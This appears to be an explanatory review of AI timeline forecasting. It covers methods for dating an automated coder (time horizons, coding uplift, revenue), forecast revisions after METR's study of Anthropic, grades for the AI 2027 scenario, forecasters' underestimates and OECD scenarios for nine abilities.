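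| Abilities required | All by 2030 if independent | All by 2030 if half the variance is shared | All by 2030 if they move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

Two forecasters can therefore agree about every ability and still disagree greatly about when AI will be able to do the job. The size of the difference in years depends on how uncertain the date for each ability is. If five abilities have independent dates, each with a standard deviation of five years, the median date for having all five is five to six years after the median for each one.

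The general factor in benchmark scores suggests that AI abilities are far from independent. But it is weak evidence about abilities that no current model has, and lacking one of those could prevent a model from doing the whole job. A missing ability matters less when any one of several is enough. If an attacker needs only one of the five abilities, and they arrive independently, the chance that at least one arrives by 2030 is 97%.

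### Three ways to date an automated coder

AI Futures Project's original method extrapolates METR's time horizons until they reach the length an automated coder would supposedly need. In April, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also estimated that horizons were doubling every four months. Going from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February 2026 to one year (2,000 working hours) takes 10.7 doublings, which at that rate puts the automated coder in about September 2029.

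That is more than a year after his median, so his forecast depends on the doublings speeding up. Forecasters disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* lists this among the method's main weaknesses. Another weakness is that nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. This may matter less for the predicted date, since tripling the required horizon delays it by only about six months if horizons double every four months.

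The group's preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows the results for other estimates of current uplift and for a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derives from Anthropic's staff surveys.

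| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Date if uplift doubles every 5 months | Date if uplift doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2x | 4.2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The two lowest estimates come from METR's study and the highest from Anthropic's staff survey. The dates are nearly three years apart, so the main uncertainty is how much AI helps now.

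For the third method, the group extrapolates the leading developer's revenue from its past relationship with the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guesses how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Customers pay for a wide range of abilities, so this method uses revenue, a broad measure, to predict when a narrow milestone will be reached. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, but the group assumes growth will slow and uses medians of five- to sevenfold.

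Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him basically the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three and the group says it may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

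Halstead also suggests that AI systems' technical skill may improve faster than their judgement and their alignment with what people want. If the three are complements, uplift could stop growing exponentially even while technical skill keeps improving. The simple uplift method can't account for this, because it extrapolates from a period when technical skill may have been the main constraint.

### A forecast that moved three years in three months

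Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts sharply because of METR's investigation of Anthropic. In November 2026, they estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical level. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather use with no human researchers than employ its best researchers without AI. It has to choose good research directions as well as write code, so it is a broader milestone than an automated coder. Lifland's median for it moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

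The group again used several methods. Simple extrapolations of research judgement, labour uplift and the share of work that Claude does gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gave a median of February 2027 when the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7x estimate. But those futures were unlikely under the model, which had just made a bad prediction for reasons the group hasn't worked out.

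The revision also depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were now 1.3 to 3 times what it was. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its contribution could be about 1.2x to 2.6x. According to Zvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, so a result at the low end of METR's range would hardly have surprised him.

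Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argues that people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described similar progress.

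### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate research and reach superintelligence in 2027. The group thought that year the most likely, but their median dates were somewhat later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. They would therefore not have been surprised if events ran somewhat behind the scenario.

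In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. By August, the group's estimate was 70 to 90%.

The overall figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario's leading company reached that level in June. Averaging the grades over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the overall figure in February from 65% to 75%.

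The speed-up of AI research, which drives the scenario's most important consequences, was well behind schedule in both February and August. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated it was five months ahead. Some of that change may be real, but some may come from a change in method, because the earlier grades relied on rough judgements about how much AI was helping and the November grade relies on METR's estimate for one company. The 75% figure is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI could automate research.

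### Did forecasters misjudge ability or its effects?

Most other forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of progress with forecasts, including his own as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The table also includes the panel's forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

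| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | 14% (median expert) | 33% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd's forecast) | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
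| GDP and employment | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd gives a still higher result for LiveCodeBench Pro, 53% by the end of 2025. Either way, the panel's median was far too low.

Part of the error came from how forecasters read test scores. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Anyone who adds the same number of points each year will therefore predict too small a rise while scores are low. Todd was also unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

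Forecasters also misjudged how uneven AI would be. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that time horizons seem to be about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected them to be only about four times as long. A forecast based on METR's average could therefore be much too low for one kind of programming and too high for another.

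The forecasts of use and revenue were also too low, but expectations that GDP and employment would barely change have held up so far. Many forecasters would probably have predicted larger economic effects if they had known how much AI would improve. They may have been right about GDP because they both underestimated AI's ability and overestimated how quickly ability affects the economy. The effects could also be delayed.

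In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the main error comes earlier, when forecasters assume that success on benchmarks will carry over to real work. In data from inside AI companies, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's horizons from the capabilities index gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predict.

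Some of that gap arises because METR uses the times of generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of three to four times, close to the two to three times that Redwood Research estimates for tasks at AI companies. Researchers may also give better models messier tasks of the same length, which would make progress look slower than it is. Even so, Naam's data are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that an employer can hand over to an AI model.

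### How little the record can show

Every forecast of ability, use or revenue in the table was too low, but faster progress since 2024 probably raised all five results, so they are much weaker evidence of bias than five independent misses would be. Suppose the forecasters were unbiased and each result was equally likely to fall above or below its forecast. The probability of all five falling above would be 3% if the results were independent, but 50% if one shared cause decided them all. As with the five abilities, the strength of the evidence depends on how closely the results move together.

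Several forecasting questions are also hard to settle. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but validating the proof could take years. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar difficulty. Its author had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, decided over the summer that she was wrong, and then found the case less clear than she had assumed.

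On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later even as AI's benchmark scores rose, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. This is probably because the question requires one system to pass several quite different tests, so progress on most of them isn't enough. The date for a more demanding "general AI system" was October 2032, so these forecasters expected the extra breadth to take about four more years.

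80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and finds that all of them have moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years, but that none seems especially reliable. The forecasting questions resolved so far mostly cover benchmarks and revenue over a year or two. None of them tests whether broad ability soon follows automated research, the point on which AI Futures Project and the institute's panel disagree most.

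### Scenarios for nine abilities

Some institutions describe several possible futures instead of giving a date. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), scores AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. It describes four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It treats all four as plausible but assigns them no probabilities.

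Each scenario has variants in which some abilities improve more than others. The table compares the main stalled scenario with two of its variants and with the scenario in which progress slows. The other five abilities, such as vision and physical manipulation, have the same scores in all four columns.

| Ability | Progress stalls | Stalls, narrow tools | Stalls, simple agents | Progress slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
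| Language | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The narrow tools and the simple agents have the same average score but very different uses, so a forecast of the average would not distinguish them. Better problem solving produces tools for coding, proving theorems or supporting medical diagnosis, but a person still has to link the tasks together. Better metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own reasoning, produces agents that can complete simple computer tasks by themselves.

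The scenarios rely on evidence up to October 2025, and part of the stalled scenario was out of date almost immediately. In that scenario, the 50% time horizon for software is four hours in 2030, but METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same month as the paper. The scenario's horizon for operating a computer is only three minutes, so progress in software doesn't rule out a stall in other abilities.

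The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a similarly wide range. They think that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. The report draws on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, so its agreement with them isn't independent confirmation. A range this wide helps governments prepare for several outcomes, but almost any result would fit it.
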